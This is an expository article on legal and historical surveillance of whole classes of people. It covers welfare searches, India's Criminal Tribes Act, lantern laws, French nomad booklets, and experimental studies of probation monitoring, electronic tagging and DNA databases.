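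In *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014), a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously struck down Florida's law requiring drug tests for welfare applicants. Judge Stanley Marcus wrote that the Supreme Court had allowed drug tests without suspicion only for schoolchildren and people in especially dangerous or sensitive jobs. Florida wanted to protect children, prepare people for work and save public money, but a state has those aims for everyone. Florida had not shown that applicants used drugs more than other people, or that much of the benefit money went to drugs.

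Florida also relied on a consent form that Lebron had signed, though he later withdrew his consent. Marcus treated consent as one factor in judging whether a search was reasonable, because otherwise a state could avoid the reasonableness test by making people sign a form. He left open the possibility that some benefits are unworkable without searches. A state that offered free drug treatment, for example, might need to test its patients.

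Marcus distinguished the home visits because the Supreme Court had not considered them searches, whereas a urine test plainly was one. He also thought the test was more intrusive, since it could reveal private medical facts. The result is still strange, because judges usually give the home the Fourth Amendment's strongest protection. A better explanation may be that the visits checked something the benefit depended on. A family's need for money depends on who lives with them and what they own, but a parent who smokes marijuana may need it just as much as one who doesn't.

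### A poverty exception

In *The Poverty Exception to the Fourth Amendment*, Slobogin (2003) argued from these cases that the Supreme Court's rules protect people less if they are poor. One reason is that a test based on reasonable expectations of privacy favours people who can afford a detached house, a fence and thick walls. William Stuntz, another law professor, had made similar observations, but suspected that police search the poor because the law makes it easier. He proposed relaxing the rules to make wealthy people easier to investigate. Slobogin thought this explanation was probably wrong and that relaxing the rules would not end the inequality.

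Homelessness is the extreme case. When police arrest someone, they may search what that person is carrying. Fields (2026) observes in *Searches and Seizures of the Unhoused* that for many homeless people, this exposes everything they own.

Slobogin's explanation does not fit James, who had a private home and did not want officials to enter it. Budd's explanation in *A Fourth Amendment for the Poor Alone* (2010) does. He argues that judges treat poverty as a moral failing and let it replace the individual suspicion they would normally require. As evidence, he points out that the reasoning in recent home-visit rulings is not limited to the poor. If it were applied to everyone who receives something from the government, officials could search many middle-class homes, which the public would not accept. He concludes that the poor have become a "subconstitutional class".

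Budd later found in *Pledge Your Body for Your Bread* that more than half the states had considered drug-testing bills since 2007, most of which did not require suspicion of drug use. Lebron's victory counts against the broadest version of Budd's argument, since the judges in that case refused to assume that poor people were more likely to use drugs. But they left the Supreme Court's ruling on home visits in place.

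In *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017), Khiara Bridges, a law professor and anthropologist, argues that poor mothers in practice have no right to privacy, rather than a right that courts fail to enforce. In her view, Americans tend to blame poverty on bad character, and so assume that a poor mother would use her privacy to do something harmful. This is hard to prove from judgments, because judges rarely say such things openly, though Blackmun came fairly close. In a footnote he drew on the welfare agency's file to describe James as evasive and sometimes belligerent, and mentioned that her son had suffered a skull fracture, although New York had not accused her of abuse or fraud.

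*Privacy as a Luxury Not for the Poor* (Gilman, 2016) discusses James's case as part of a book about the clients and lawyers behind major poverty cases. James's lawyer, Jonathan Weiss, came from Mobilization for Youth Legal Services, according to Legal Aid History. A history of the people involved helps correct the Supreme Court's account. James lost without any judge hearing live testimony, so the justices knew her mainly through written statements and a file kept by the agency she was suing.

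Defenders of these checks usually reply that a state may check how its money is spent. Even Tobriner accepted this when he condemned the Alameda raids. Benefits for people in need require some proof of need, and a programme that pays anyone who asks may lose public support and run short of money for those who qualify. This justifies checking, but it doesn't explain why other recipients of public money escape the checks, or settle how intrusive they may be. Tobriner required the county to use the least intrusive method that would work, whereas Tashima followed later Supreme Court decisions that do not require this.

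### From homes to records

Comparing government records may reduce the need to visit welfare recipients' homes. In the Netherlands, officials used System Risk Indication (SyRI) to combine data such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debt records. The system flagged people for possible fraud investigations, and the government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

Privacy groups and others sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI under Article 8. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But the government would not reveal how the system calculated risk, partly because it feared that people would learn to evade it, so the judges could not check whether the intrusion was justified. People also had no good way to find out that the system had flagged them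 or to contest the result. The judges worried, too, that the system might discriminate against poor people and immigrants without anyone noticing. The government did not appeal. It was already facing the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

In the Hague case, the state had to justify its record-linking system because it interfered with private life, and the system's secrecy made that very difficult. The court did not have to decide whether linking records was a search or whether claimants had agreed to it.

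In Britain, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows the benefits department to require banks to look for signs of ineligibility in accounts that receive certain means-tested benefits. One such sign is savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Banks report the accounts they find but may not hand over claimants' transactions. The Act also provides for an independent reviewer, and ministers promised that officials, not software, would decide whether to stop payments. The government planned to introduce the checks in stages from 2026.

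The department needs no suspicion before a bank checks a claimant's account, so this is a surveillance tier, though a much less intrusive one than Project 100%. British banks already report savers' interest to the tax authority, so claimants are not the only people subject to bulk reporting. The objection that defeated SyRI would also be harder to make, because the savings limit is public and claimants can see whether they have exceeded it. A challenger would probably do better to attack the blanket coverage, as S. and Marper did in their DNA case.

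## Historical records of classes watched from birth

Parolees can leave the watched class when their sentences end, and welfare recipients can leave it by giving up their benefits, if they can do without the money. Some governments have also watched classes that people entered at birth. British India registered whole communities as "criminal tribes", American colonies and states tracked Black people through lantern laws and registers, and France made travelling people carry identity booklets. Historians have studied these cases closely, partly because they lasted a long time and did great harm. The cases show what can happen when a government watches people from birth, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often it happens.

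### The Criminal Tribes Act

In October 1871 the council that made laws for British India met at Simla to consider a bill for registering criminal tribes. According to the Council of the Governor General of India's *Abstract of the Proceedings*, the council's legal member, James Fitzjames Stephen, admitted that with any such law it was difficult "not to confound the innocent with the guilty", but he thought the aim was worth some risk.

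Provincial officials in northern India had pressed for the law. They had already been registering suspected groups and holding roll calls in Punjab, Oudh and the North-Western Provinces, but they had no power to punish people who ignored the rules, and the Punjab courts had declared the rules illegal. Officials blamed this for an alarming rise in crime.

Stephen's main evidence concerned the Meenas of Shajanpur, a village near Delhi. A superintendent in charge of suppressing dacoity (gang robbery) had reported that as many as 500 adult Meenas lived there and made their living by robbing distant places. He described their masonry houses, fast camels, gold necklaces and lavish weddings, and estimated that their land could support only a quarter of them. His report was a good reason to investigate the village, but it did not show which residents had robbed anyone.

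Judges had already raised that objection. Police had arrested fifty-seven men in the city of Ajmere, and a local official had sentenced them to seven years in prison for preparing to commit dacoity. The High Court at Agra recommended releasing them. It was not clear that they were all Meenas, and the judges held that being a Meena was neither a crime nor evidence of one. The superintendent replied that Meenas were well-known robbers, so a group of them hiding far from home under false names probably meant to rob someone. He may have been right about some of them, since informers later identified several as dacoits. Stephen did not blame the judges, but his bill would change the law they had applied so that being a Meena was enough to put a man under watch.

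Stephen had at first left tribes with no fixed home out of the bill. He argued that a tribe of basket-makers was not a criminal class just because its members sometimes stole, and that stopping them from wandering might stop them from earning a living. The provincial governments objected, and the final bill covered wandering tribes too. The commander-in-chief welcomed it partly because, he said, it would help the government learn what its subjects were doing.

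*Criminal Tribes Act, 1871*, on Indian Kanoon, sets out how the government added a group to the class. A provincial government that believed a "tribe, gang or class" was addicted to serious crime reported its reasons to the Governor General, along with a plan for the group to earn a living. If he approved, the province published a notice declaring the group criminal. No court could question the notice, even if officials had not followed the procedure.

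A magistrate then summoned the members to register. Anyone who objected to being registered could complain to the same magistrate, who could keep or remove the name "as he may see fit". A senior official could review his decision. The magistrate had to give reasons for removing a name but not for keeping it.

Registered people had to live within set limits and answer roll calls. They needed a pass to leave, and it could specify where they went, how long they stayed away and which officers they reported to. Officials could inspect their homes. Breaking a rule could lead to six months' hard imprisonment, a fine or a whipping, and any police officer or village watchman could arrest a registered person found outside the limits without a pass. Village headmen and landowners committed an offence if they failed to report that a member of the tribe had left or that a suspected member had arrived.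 The Act allowed provinces to make rules for discharging people, but it set no end date and did not say how anyone could earn a discharge.

A second part of the Act covered people it called eunuchs, including hijras, a South Asian community whose members are usually assigned male at birth and live as women or as a third gender. On paper, this part was more selective, because officials could register only those they reasonably suspected of kidnapping or castrating children, or of sodomy. But a registered person could go to prison for wearing women's clothes in public, and could not adopt a son or make a will.

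### Eighty-one years of registration

The Supreme Court of India's *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India* (2024), a ruling on caste discrimination in prisons, describes the legislation that followed. In 1897 legislators let officials take children as young as four from parents they considered "irreclaimable" and place them in reformatory settlements. That January, a speaker in the debate in the Council of the Governor General of India complained that officials had overlooked the Sansiahs, "the worst tribe of all". A new Act in 1911 covered all of British India, added fingerprinting, and let provinces declare a tribe criminal without the Governor General's permission.

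Some of the princely states, which Indian rulers governed under British supremacy, were harsher. In Gwalior, a member of a criminal tribe could go to prison for a year for keeping a horse or a bicycle. Bhopal held four roll calls a night, at 6 p.m., midnight, 4 a.m. and 6 a.m.

Officials eventually declared about 150 tribes and castes criminal. H. J. Khandekar, a member of the assembly that wrote India's constitution, said in a January 1947 speech that the law described ten million people as criminal from birth, and he also spoke of hundreds of thousands whom officials had declared criminal. The larger figure probably includes everyone in the named communities, and the smaller one may be closer to the number on the registers.

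A committee that examined the settlements in 1919 recommended that their residents eventually join the general population, but the system continued. Thirty years later, the government of independent India appointed another committee to consider whether the Act should exist at all. It toured several regions and concluded that, apart from "a few hardened criminals", people in the tribes were as good as others of the same economic and social position. Stephen had argued that because Indian castes handed down trades, some must have handed down crime. The committee answered that "criminality is not hereditary". It also pointed out that officials had declared families criminal although nobody in them had ever broken the law.

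India's new government, whose constitution promised equality, repealed the Act, but not until 31 August 1952, two years after the constitution came into force. Gandee (2018) contrasts that date with India's independence five years earlier. Courts had no part in the repeal because the Act had kept them out.

### Habitual offenders

The committee recommended keeping police surveillance, but under a national law for habitual offenders of any background that would apply only after two convictions for serious offences. The states passed their own laws instead, some of them before the repeal. Bombay's law required a court to approve any restrictions. Madras dropped roll calls and fingerprinting, but gave people no chance to defend themselves against restriction orders.

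Rajasthan's 1950 law treated every member of a notified tribe as a habitual criminal until a magistrate declared in writing that he no longer was. Anyone else needed at least three convictions to be classed as one. The committee called this "hardly any improvement" on the old Act. Most later state laws required three prison sentences for everyone, but they still barred courts from reviewing official orders.

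Those laws at least put people under watch for what they had done, but prison rules often singled people out for their tribe. A 1987 rule in Madhya Pradesh let the state treat any member of a "denotified" tribe (one the old Act had named) as a habitual criminal. In West Bengal, prison officials could not appoint "men of wandering tribes" as night guards because such men supposedly had a natural tendency to escape.

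In October 2024, the Supreme Court of India struck down rules like these. It called the habitual offender classification "constitutionally suspect" and said that officials had used it to target denotified tribes. But nobody had challenged the state laws, so the court left them in force and urged the states to reconsider them. It also told prisons to delete the caste column from their registers and police not to arrest members of these tribes arbitrarily.

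A few months later the government told Parliament that fourteen states and territories still had such laws, according to The Hindu's *How do habitual offender laws discriminate?*. In late 2025 lawyers challenged Madhya Pradesh's law, arguing that its definition was too vague, Supreme Today reported. Vinod and Erinjingat (2024), in *Caste Discrimination in Indian Prisons Case*, doubt that litigation will be enough, because judges can deal with only one law or one prison at a time. They propose a monitoring body under judicial supervision.

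Police records are harder to get rid of than a statute. Earlier in 2024 the same court considered history sheets, the files that police keep on people they regard as bad characters. It cited allegations in studies that officers opened these files selectively on members of denotified tribes, much as in colonial times. The judges were unsure how reliable the studies were, but they asked every state to audit its files.

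The 1871 Act may not have caused all of this. The anthropologist Anastasia Piliavsky, whom the Supreme Court cites, found that Indians had stereotypes about criminal tribes long before British rule, so some police would probably have treated these communities as suspects even without the Act. But the Act gave officials a list of names, which remained useful to them after 1952. Gandee found that in Punjab the independent state built the category into its own administration.

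### Lantern laws in New York

In April 1712 a group of enslaved Africans set a fire in New York City and fought the white people who came to it. According to the History News Network, they lit the fire to draw their enslavers out. Nine white people died. Murdock (2023) writes in *These Lantern Laws Laid The Groundwork For Modern-Day Surveillance And Stop-And-Frisk* that the authorities then killed at least twenty Black people, some of whom they burned alive.

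The following March the city's council passed what historians call a lantern law. Enslaved Black and Indigenous people over fourteen could not be out at night without a lantern whose light "may be plainly seen", quoted in Splinter's *New York City has been shining surveillance lights on its black population*. A later version from 1731, *A Law for Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time*, which Sharpas signed for the council, applied from an hour after sunset. People did not need a lantern if their owner or a white member of the household was with them. Anyone in the city could seize an enslaved person who broke the rule.

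The council had better evidence of danger than Stephen did, because the revolt had happened in its own city. But slavery had given people a reason to revolt, and the council responded by restricting everyone it enslaved.

Other rules made ordinary movement risky. Social History for Every Classroom describes a walk on which an enslaved man named Pedro met four companions. A 1730 law punished meetings of more than three enslaved people with up to forty lashes, unless they were working for their owners. Only one of the five, who was fetching water, was working. If Pedro had set out before sunrise without a lantern, he had also broken the lantern law.

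The sociologist Simone Browne made lantern laws widely known in her book *Dark Matters* (2015). She calls the practice of keeping Black people visible "black luminosity," an idea she discussed in an interview with Claudia Garcia-Rojas. A lantern let any white passer-by see that an enslaved person was there, though it revealed little about what that person was planning. The city therefore needed few officers to enforce the rule. *Slavery, Surveillance, and Carceral Culture in Early New York City*, a doctoral dissertation, adds that officials encouraged white people who owned no slaves to inform on enslaved people. It also describes restrictions on freeing people and on land ownership by freed people.

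Boston had lantern laws too, according to the Hampton Institute. New York's cannot have outlasted slavery, which the state abolished in 1827.

### Registers of free Black people

Being on a register could also protect a Black person. In 1783, as the British army prepared to leave New York after losing the American war, officials compiled the Book of Negroes, which listed about three thousand formerly enslaved people with their appearance, destination and, where relevant, previous owner. *Digital Dark Matters*, Greene's review of Browne's book, explains that people lobbied to be included because they needed the entry to sail to Canada or Europe. Anyone left behind risked being enslaved again.

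From 1793, Virginia required free Black people to register with a local clerk, and those in towns had to renew every year. Surviving registers record each person's age, colour, height and scars, and whether they were born free or who had freed them. Someone without a registration certificate could go to jail. Legislators justified the law by complaining that enslaved people were passing as free and hiring themselves out, so their evidence concerned escapes from slavery, not crimes by free people.

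A certificate was nevertheless worth having, because Virginia's courts presumed that a Black person was enslaved unless there was proof otherwise. The state had created the danger that the certificate protected people from, so their willingness to register is weak evidence that they accepted the system.

Registration lasted seventy-two years, until the Civil War ended slavery in 1865. Some southern states quickly found substitutes. That November, Mississippi passed a law requiring Black residents to have written proof of a home or job every January. Congress responded to laws of this kind with the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and the Fourteenth Amendment. Browne sees a more distant legacy in the floodlights that New York police have set up around public housing. The method is similar, but the connection is less direct than in India, where habitual offender laws replaced the old Act.

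### Travelling people in France

A French law of 16 July 1912 put "nomads" under surveillance, meaning people with no fixed home who did not belong to a recognised travelling trade. The state never officially defined this class by descent, but in practice most of its members were Roma, Sinti, Yenish or from related communities. A child born in a caravan entered the class with its parents and could leave it only by settling down.

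A French law required nomads to carry a booklet containing their photograph, fingerprints and body measurements, and to have it stamped whenever they arrived in a place or left it. Rural politicians, mayors and newspapers had pressed for the law, complaining of theft, begging and trespassing. It did not take anyone's individual record into account. In April 1940 the government banned nomads from travelling for the rest of the war, saying they might be spies. The French and German authorities then interned about 6,500 people, and the last of them did not leave the camps until 1946, well after the liberation of France.

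The booklets outlasted the camps. Parliament replaced the 1912 law only in 1969, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2012-279 QPC du 5 octobre 2012* (2012), and the new law divided travelling people among three documents:

| Document | Main holders | End |
|---|---|---|
| Special booklet (*livret spécial*) | Travelling traders | Repealed in 2017 |
| Booklet (*livret*) | People living in caravans or vehicles who had a regular income | Repealed in 2017 |
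| Card (*carnet*) | People living in caravans or vehicles who had no regular income | Struck down in 2012 |

Under French law, officials monitored the poorest travellers most closely. They had to stamp these travellers' cards every three months, as the Défenseur des droits (2015), France's official rights watchdog, explains. Anyone who travelled without a card could go to prison for up to a year.

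A traveller identified in court papers as Jean-Claude P. challenged the law. In *Decision no. 2012-279 QPC of 5 October 2012*, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck down the card and a rule that made travellers wait three years before they could register to vote in the town to which officials had attached them. The ruling took effect on publication (Conseil d'État, 2014).

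The court upheld the other two documents. It reasoned that the state needed some way to identify and find people with no fixed address, and that the law did not discriminate by ethnic origin because it applied to anyone living that way. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the card failed because it treated some travellers worse than others. The court was mainly comparing travellers with each other, as San Diego did with welfare applicants when it argued that it visited all of them. That comparison does little to answer a traveller who objects that settled people carry no booklet.

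Politicians had to settle that question. In the summer of 2012, before the ruling, Senator Esther Benbassa had proposed repealing the 1969 law and Senator Pierre Hérisson had proposed bringing it closer to the ordinary rules, according to the Assemblée nationale. Parliament repealed the law in January 2017, ending a system of booklets that had lasted more than a century. Some separate rules remained, including a 2000 law on where travelling people may park their caravans, which the Conseil constitutionnel considered in 2019.

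## Experiments and statistical studies of heavier monitoring

Justice Scalia upheld the search of Joseph Griffin's apartment in 1987, citing an article by the criminologist Joan Petersilia as evidence that closer supervision can reduce reoffending. Petersilia and her colleague Susan Turner then tested the idea in what may have been the largest randomised experiment in the history of American corrections, and found little support for it.

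Randomisation matters here because officials tend to monitor the people they consider most dangerous, who would probably reoffend more than others even if monitoring did some good. In a randomised trial, researchers assign heavier monitoring by lottery, so the two groups are alike on average at the start. Where there was no lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, such as a new law or a court rota that happened to treat similar people differently. All the studies in this section are about people charged with or convicted of crimes, so they are weak evidence about immigrants or welfare recipients.

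### Why closer watching finds more rule-breaking

Even when a lottery decides who is monitored more heavily, researchers can usually count only the offences that somebody records. Suppose 30 per cent of the probationers in each of two groups of 1,000 break a rule. Officers rarely see the first group and catch 20 per cent of its rule-breakers, but they see the second group often and catch 80 per cent. They will record 60 violations in the first group and 240 in the second, although both groups behaved the same way.

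| Group of 1,000 | Share who break a rule | Share of rule-breakers caught | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly watched | 30% | 20% | 60 |
| Closely watched, same behaviour | 30% | 80% | 240 |
| Closely watched, half the rule-breaking | 15% | 80% | 120 |
| Closely watched, a quarter of the rule-breaking | 7.5% | 80% | 60 |

In the last row, the closely watched group breaks the rules a quarter as often as the lightly watched one but has no fewer recorded violations. A rise in recorded violations is therefore hard to interpret, while a fall is better evidence that behavior improved, because it happened despite better detection.

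The problem is worst for technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules, such as missing a curfew or failing a drug test. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not the burglar is on probation, but a person can fail a drug test only if an officer orders one. Justice Thomas cited two figures against California's parolees in 2006. In one of them, most of the returns to prison were for parole violations, so the figure partly measured how closely officers were watching.

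### Intensive supervision

In the 1980s, every American state adopted some form of intensive supervision for adult offenders, as a punishment between prison and ordinary probation. Officers met offenders more often, tested them for drugs without warning and enforced the rules more strictly. States hoped this would reduce crime, save money and relieve crowded prisons.

Petersilia and Turner's *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (1993) covers fourteen intensive supervision programmes in nine states. About 2,000 adults took part between 1986 and 1991, most of them men in their late twenties or early thirties with long criminal records. People whose current conviction was for a violent crime were ineligible. Each person was randomly assigned to intensive supervision or the usual sanction, and the researchers followed both groups for a year. In each cell below, the first figure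 is for intensive supervision and the second is for the usual sanction.

| Site | Meetings per month | Arrested | Technical violation | Returned to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 5.8 / 1.6 | 37% / 33% | 65% / 38% | 24% / 15% |
| Houston, Texas | 4.0 / 1.9 | 44% / 40% | 81% / 33% | 35% / 20% |
| Seattle, Washington | 3.4 / 0.8 | 46% / 36% | 73% / 48% | 6% / 5% |
| Macon, Georgia | 16.1 / 17.7 | 42% / 38% | 100% / 96% | 8% / 21% |
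| Ventura County, California | 7.4 / 3.0 | 32% / 53% | 70% / 73% | 23% / 28% |

The averages for usual supervision cover only eight of the fourteen sites, so the comparison in the top row is rough. Even so, the gap in technical violations is far larger than the gap in arrests, and the arrest gap could be due to chance. The researchers also found no difference in how often the arrests led to convictions.

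Petersilia and Turner thought the extra violations came largely from the programmes themselves. The programmes added rules that people could break, and because about half of the offenders were dependent on drugs, frequent drug tests were almost certain to produce failures. In Macon, where ordinary supervision already involved more than sixteen meetings a month, nearly everyone in both groups had a violation.

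At the California and Texas sites, the researchers found that offenders with technical violations were generally no more likely than others to be arrested for a new crime. This is evidence against an argument that supporters of intensive supervision could make, that a technical violation is a warning sign and officers who act on it prevent a crime. The evidence is not conclusive, because offenders jailed for a violation have less time to commit new crimes, which could hide a real connection between violations and crime.

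In Houston, intensive supervision made prison crowding worse. Officials sent 21 per cent of intensively supervised parolees back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4 per cent of those under ordinary supervision. Across the twelve programmes that added supervision to ordinary probation or parole, the average cost per offender for the year was about $7,200, compared with $4,700 under ordinary supervision.

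In Ventura County, the main exception, intensively supervised offenders were much less likely to be arrested, a statistically significant difference. One such result among fourteen sites could be luck. Supporters could also argue that most of the other programmes were never very intensive, since the average offender spent less than two hours a month with an officer. The researchers suggested testing tougher versions and versions with more treatment. At the California and Texas sites, offenders who took part in counselling, work or similar activities reoffended less, but nobody had assigned them at random, and more motivated offenders may have chosen to take part.

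### Short jail terms for every violation

A later programme tried to make supervision work by changing how officials responded to violations. Probation officers often tolerate several violations before asking a judge to revoke probation, which can mean a long prison term. In 2004, Judge Steven Alm in Hawaii began warning probationers at a hearing that every violation would bring a quick, short stay in jail. Officers tested them for drugs at random. The programme became known as HOPE, and its supporters described the punishments as "swift, certain, and fair".

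In the first evaluation, the share of probationers with a new arrest after a year was 26 percentage points lower under HOPE than under ordinary probation. In a longer follow-up in 2016, 42 per cent of the HOPE group had faced a new charge, against 47 per cent of those on ordinary probation, a difference that could be due to chance. Twenty-eight states had started HOPE or something similar by January 2015, before the follow-up came out.

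*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of HOPE with 1,504 probationers in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. They were randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation between August 2012 and September 2014. Forty per cent of the HOPE group had a new arrest, compared with 44 per cent of the others. The HOPE group had higher rates of new convictions (28 against 26 per cent) and revoked probation (25 against 22 per cent). None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

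The HOPE group had 3,770 recorded violations, compared with 3,134 for the group on ordinary probation, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018). Officers tested the HOPE group for drugs more than five times as often but recorded only a little over twice as many drug violations. Each test was therefore less likely to lead to a violation, which may mean that HOPE probationers were using fewer drugs. It may also mean that ordinary probation officers saved their tests for people they already suspected.

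Lattimore and colleagues gave their own mouth-swab drug tests to people in both groups during follow-up interviews, so the chance of detection did not depend on the type of probation. Fewer people in the HOPE group tested positive, and fewer missed appointments, at 30 per cent against 44 per cent. Closer monitoring seems to have improved some behaviour while making the official record look worse. It did not clearly reduce crime, and it cost more, because HOPE probationers spent more days in jail and were three times as likely to enter residential treatment.

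Alm later said that he had meant HOPE's jail terms to support a strong programme of rehabilitation, not to work alone. The researchers replied that they had tested the model described in the federal government's call for applications, and that the four probation offices already assessed people's needs and referred them to treatment. They also pointed out that ordinary probation worked fairly well at some sites. Two of them revoked it for only 9 and 13 per cent of people, so HOPE could not keep many more people out of prison there. In Hawaii, where the long-term revocation rate under ordinary probation was 27 per cent, HOPE had cut it to 13 per cent.

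### Lighter supervision in Philadelphia

If extra supervision does little, officials might be able to reduce it safely. Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues tested this in a Philadelphia trial published in 2010. They used a statistical model to select 1,559 people on probation or parole who seemed unlikely to commit a serious crime. They randomly assigned some to standard supervision, with about 4.5 office visits a year, and the others to reduced supervision, with about 2.4.

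CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a US Justice Department summary of the trial, lists no significant differences in reoffending, the seriousness of new offences, time to rearrest or return to custody. The detection effect makes this result slightly less reassuring, since officers who see people less often may miss more of what they do. This is probably a small concern because the researchers mainly counted new criminal charges, and police rather than probation officers make most arrests.

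The groups differed by only about two visits a year, so the trial cannot show what would happen without any supervision. It does suggest that an agency can assess people individually and watch the safest ones less, which a surveillance tier does not allow.

### Monitoring in place of prison

Electronic tags have a better record, but mainly when judges use them instead of prison. The best-known evidence comes from the Argentine province of Buenos Aires, where judges could let people awaiting trial stay at home wearing a tag. In *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013) compared 386 men who had worn tags with 1,140 similar men who had been in prison. More than half of the tagged men were accused of aggravated robbery, and about 8 per cent of homicide.

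Over an average of almost three years after release, 22 per cent of the former prisoners returned to detention for a new crime, compared with 13 per cent of the men who had worn tags. Judges may have given tags to the men they trusted, which would make tagging look more effective than it was. But a lottery decided which judge was on duty each day, and about two thirds of judges never used tags, so a man's chance of getting one depended partly on the day police arrested him. Di Tella and Schargrodsky used this chance variation to estimate that wearing a tag instead of going to prison reduced later reoffending by 11 to 16 percentage points, or roughly half.

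The detection effect does not explain this result, because the researchers counted crimes committed after the tags came off, when officials were no longer monitoring either group. For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about whether a tag stops people from offending while they wear it. Tagged men may have reoffended less simply because they avoided Buenos Aires prisons, where conditions were very poor and they would have lived among other offenders. The benefit might be smaller in a country with better prisons.

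The province suspended tagging in October 2008 after a man with an earlier conviction involving a triple murder, whom a judge had released with a tag, went on a killing spree. On average, the men who wore tags were still less likely to reoffend than those who went to prison, but politicians and judges can expect much more blame for a murder by someone they released than for crimes that prison may have made more likely years later.

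A tag gives its wearer more freedom when it replaces a cell but less when it is added to ordinary life, so evidence about the first use is not evidence about the second. Di Tella and Schargrodsky contrast Argentina with the United States, where officials have often put tags on people who would otherwise have been under lighter supervision, a practice criminologists call net widening. In the state of Georgia, for example, Finn and Muirhead-Steves (2002) found that violent offenders who wore tags after release, and would otherwise have gone without them, reoffended about as often as violent offenders without tags. But officials may have chosen the riskier people to wear tags, in which case equal rates would point to some benefit.

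The Argentine findings would not have supplied the evidence that North Carolina lacked in Torrey Grady's case, because the alternative for him was having no tracking device. Parole searches are harder to classify, because a state might say it would release fewer people if police could not search them freely. But most states manage without that power, so the searches seem more like an addition to parole than something states need in order to grant it.

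Some offenders prefer prison to intensive supervision. In Marion County, Oregon, one of the sites in the 1993 study, a quarter of those who could have had supervision instead of prison turned it down. Petersilia and Turner suspected this was because Oregon's crowded prisons released people early, whereas the programme was certain to last a full year.

### DNA registration in Denmark

The most favourable evidence for monitoring people at liberty concerns DNA registration, which requires very little of them from day to day. Danish police could at first add someone's DNA profile to the national database only in connection with the most serious crimes, and only when they needed it for a particular investigation. In May 2005, a new law let them take DNA from anyone charged with an offence that carried a possible sentence of eighteen months or more. By October, police were adding almost 40 per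 cent of charged men to the database, up from 4 per cent.

Anker, Doleac and Landersø, in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used this sudden change as a natural experiment. They studied 38,674 men aged 18 to 30 and compared those charged in the two years before the change with those charged in the two years after, leaving out the summer of 2005, when police were still introducing the new rules. They estimated that registration cut a man's chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent, from a starting rate of about 15 per cent. After three years the estimated reduction was 4.7 points, from a rate of about 38 per cent, and the evidence for it was weaker.

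Because registration also makes men easier to catch, these figures probably understate how much crime it prevented. Anker and colleagues separated the two effects by using the delay in DNA processing. Laboratories took up to about four weeks to analyse a crime-scene sample, so a database match could not have led police to anyone they charged within three weeks of the crime. A fall in these quick charges must therefore come from men committing fewer crimes. Slower charges reflect both changes in behaviour and better detection, so comparing the two kinds shows how much the database helped the police. The researchers estimated that it raised the chance of police identifying the offender by 3 to 4 percentage points, and that a 1 per cent rise in the chance of being caught reduced crime by about 2.7 per cent over three years.

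The main weakness is that other things might have changed in Denmark at the same time. The researchers compared types of crime that the reform affected strongly with types it affected less, and found a similar pattern. When they pretended the reform had happened in other years, the effect disappeared. They also found that younger men on the database spent more time in education over the next four years, and that men aged 24 to 30 spent about four more months in work.

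American research on the same subject shows how easily detection can make deterrence hard to measure. In a working paper, Doleac (2012) reported that violent offenders on DNA databases were more likely to return to prison than similar offenders who were not, and concluded that better detection outweighed deterrence. In the published version, *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2017) found that the databases did deter the people on them.

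DNA registration worked in Denmark while intensive supervision mostly failed in the United States, probably in part because registration raised the chance of being caught for real crimes without creating new rules to break. A registered man had no curfew or extra meetings, so he could not go to jail for a technical violation or lose a job because of an appointment. The Americans also mostly had long records, whereas the Danes included people facing their first charge, among whom registration cut reoffending by 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent among those with earlier charges.

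These findings support the case of governments that want to collect DNA from people who have been charged but not convicted, as Maryland did with Alonzo King. Under European law, they would help show that registration serves a legitimate aim, but they would not answer the complaint in *S. and Marper* about keeping profiles indefinitely.

### Police registries and public websites

Studies of sex offender registration are harder because nearly every American state adopted its laws within a few years and changed them often. Researchers have also disagreed about when the laws began. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, compared their list of starting dates with those in three earlier studies and found that all four matched exactly for only twelve of the fifty states and the District of Columbia. They dated Utah's first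 registry to May 1983, while the other studies had used 1984, 1987 and 1996.

Prescott, a law professor, and Rockoff, an economist, also separated registration with the police from public notification, for example through a website, though earlier researchers had usually treated the two as one policy. They used ten years of crime reports from fifteen states, according to University of Michigan News' *Study casts doubt on sex offender notification laws*. They counted crimes reported to the police, whoever had committed them, which avoids much of the detection effect because a victim's decision to report an attack probably depends little on how closely police are watching known offenders.

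Crime reports do not show whether the attacker was already on a registry, so Prescott and Rockoff looked at how many people each registry contained. Massachusetts applied its law to anyone convicted since August 1981 and had nearly 8,000 people to register when it took effect in 1996. Michigan's registry began empty in 1995 because its law applied only to later convictions and releases. Publishing an empty registry can only deter people who do not want to end up on it. If notification also stops registrants from reoffending, it should reduce crime more in states with large registries.

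Notification laws were associated with fewer reported sex offences overall, but the reduction was smaller where states applied them to more offenders. Prescott and Rockoff concluded that the threat of exposure deterred people who were not registered, while actual exposure may have made registrants more likely to reoffend. They reasoned that registrants whose crimes are publicly known may find it harder to get work, housing and friends, and so have less to lose by going back to prison. In an average state, adding public notification to police registration slightly increased the total number of reported sex crimes, according to a press release on ScienceBlog.

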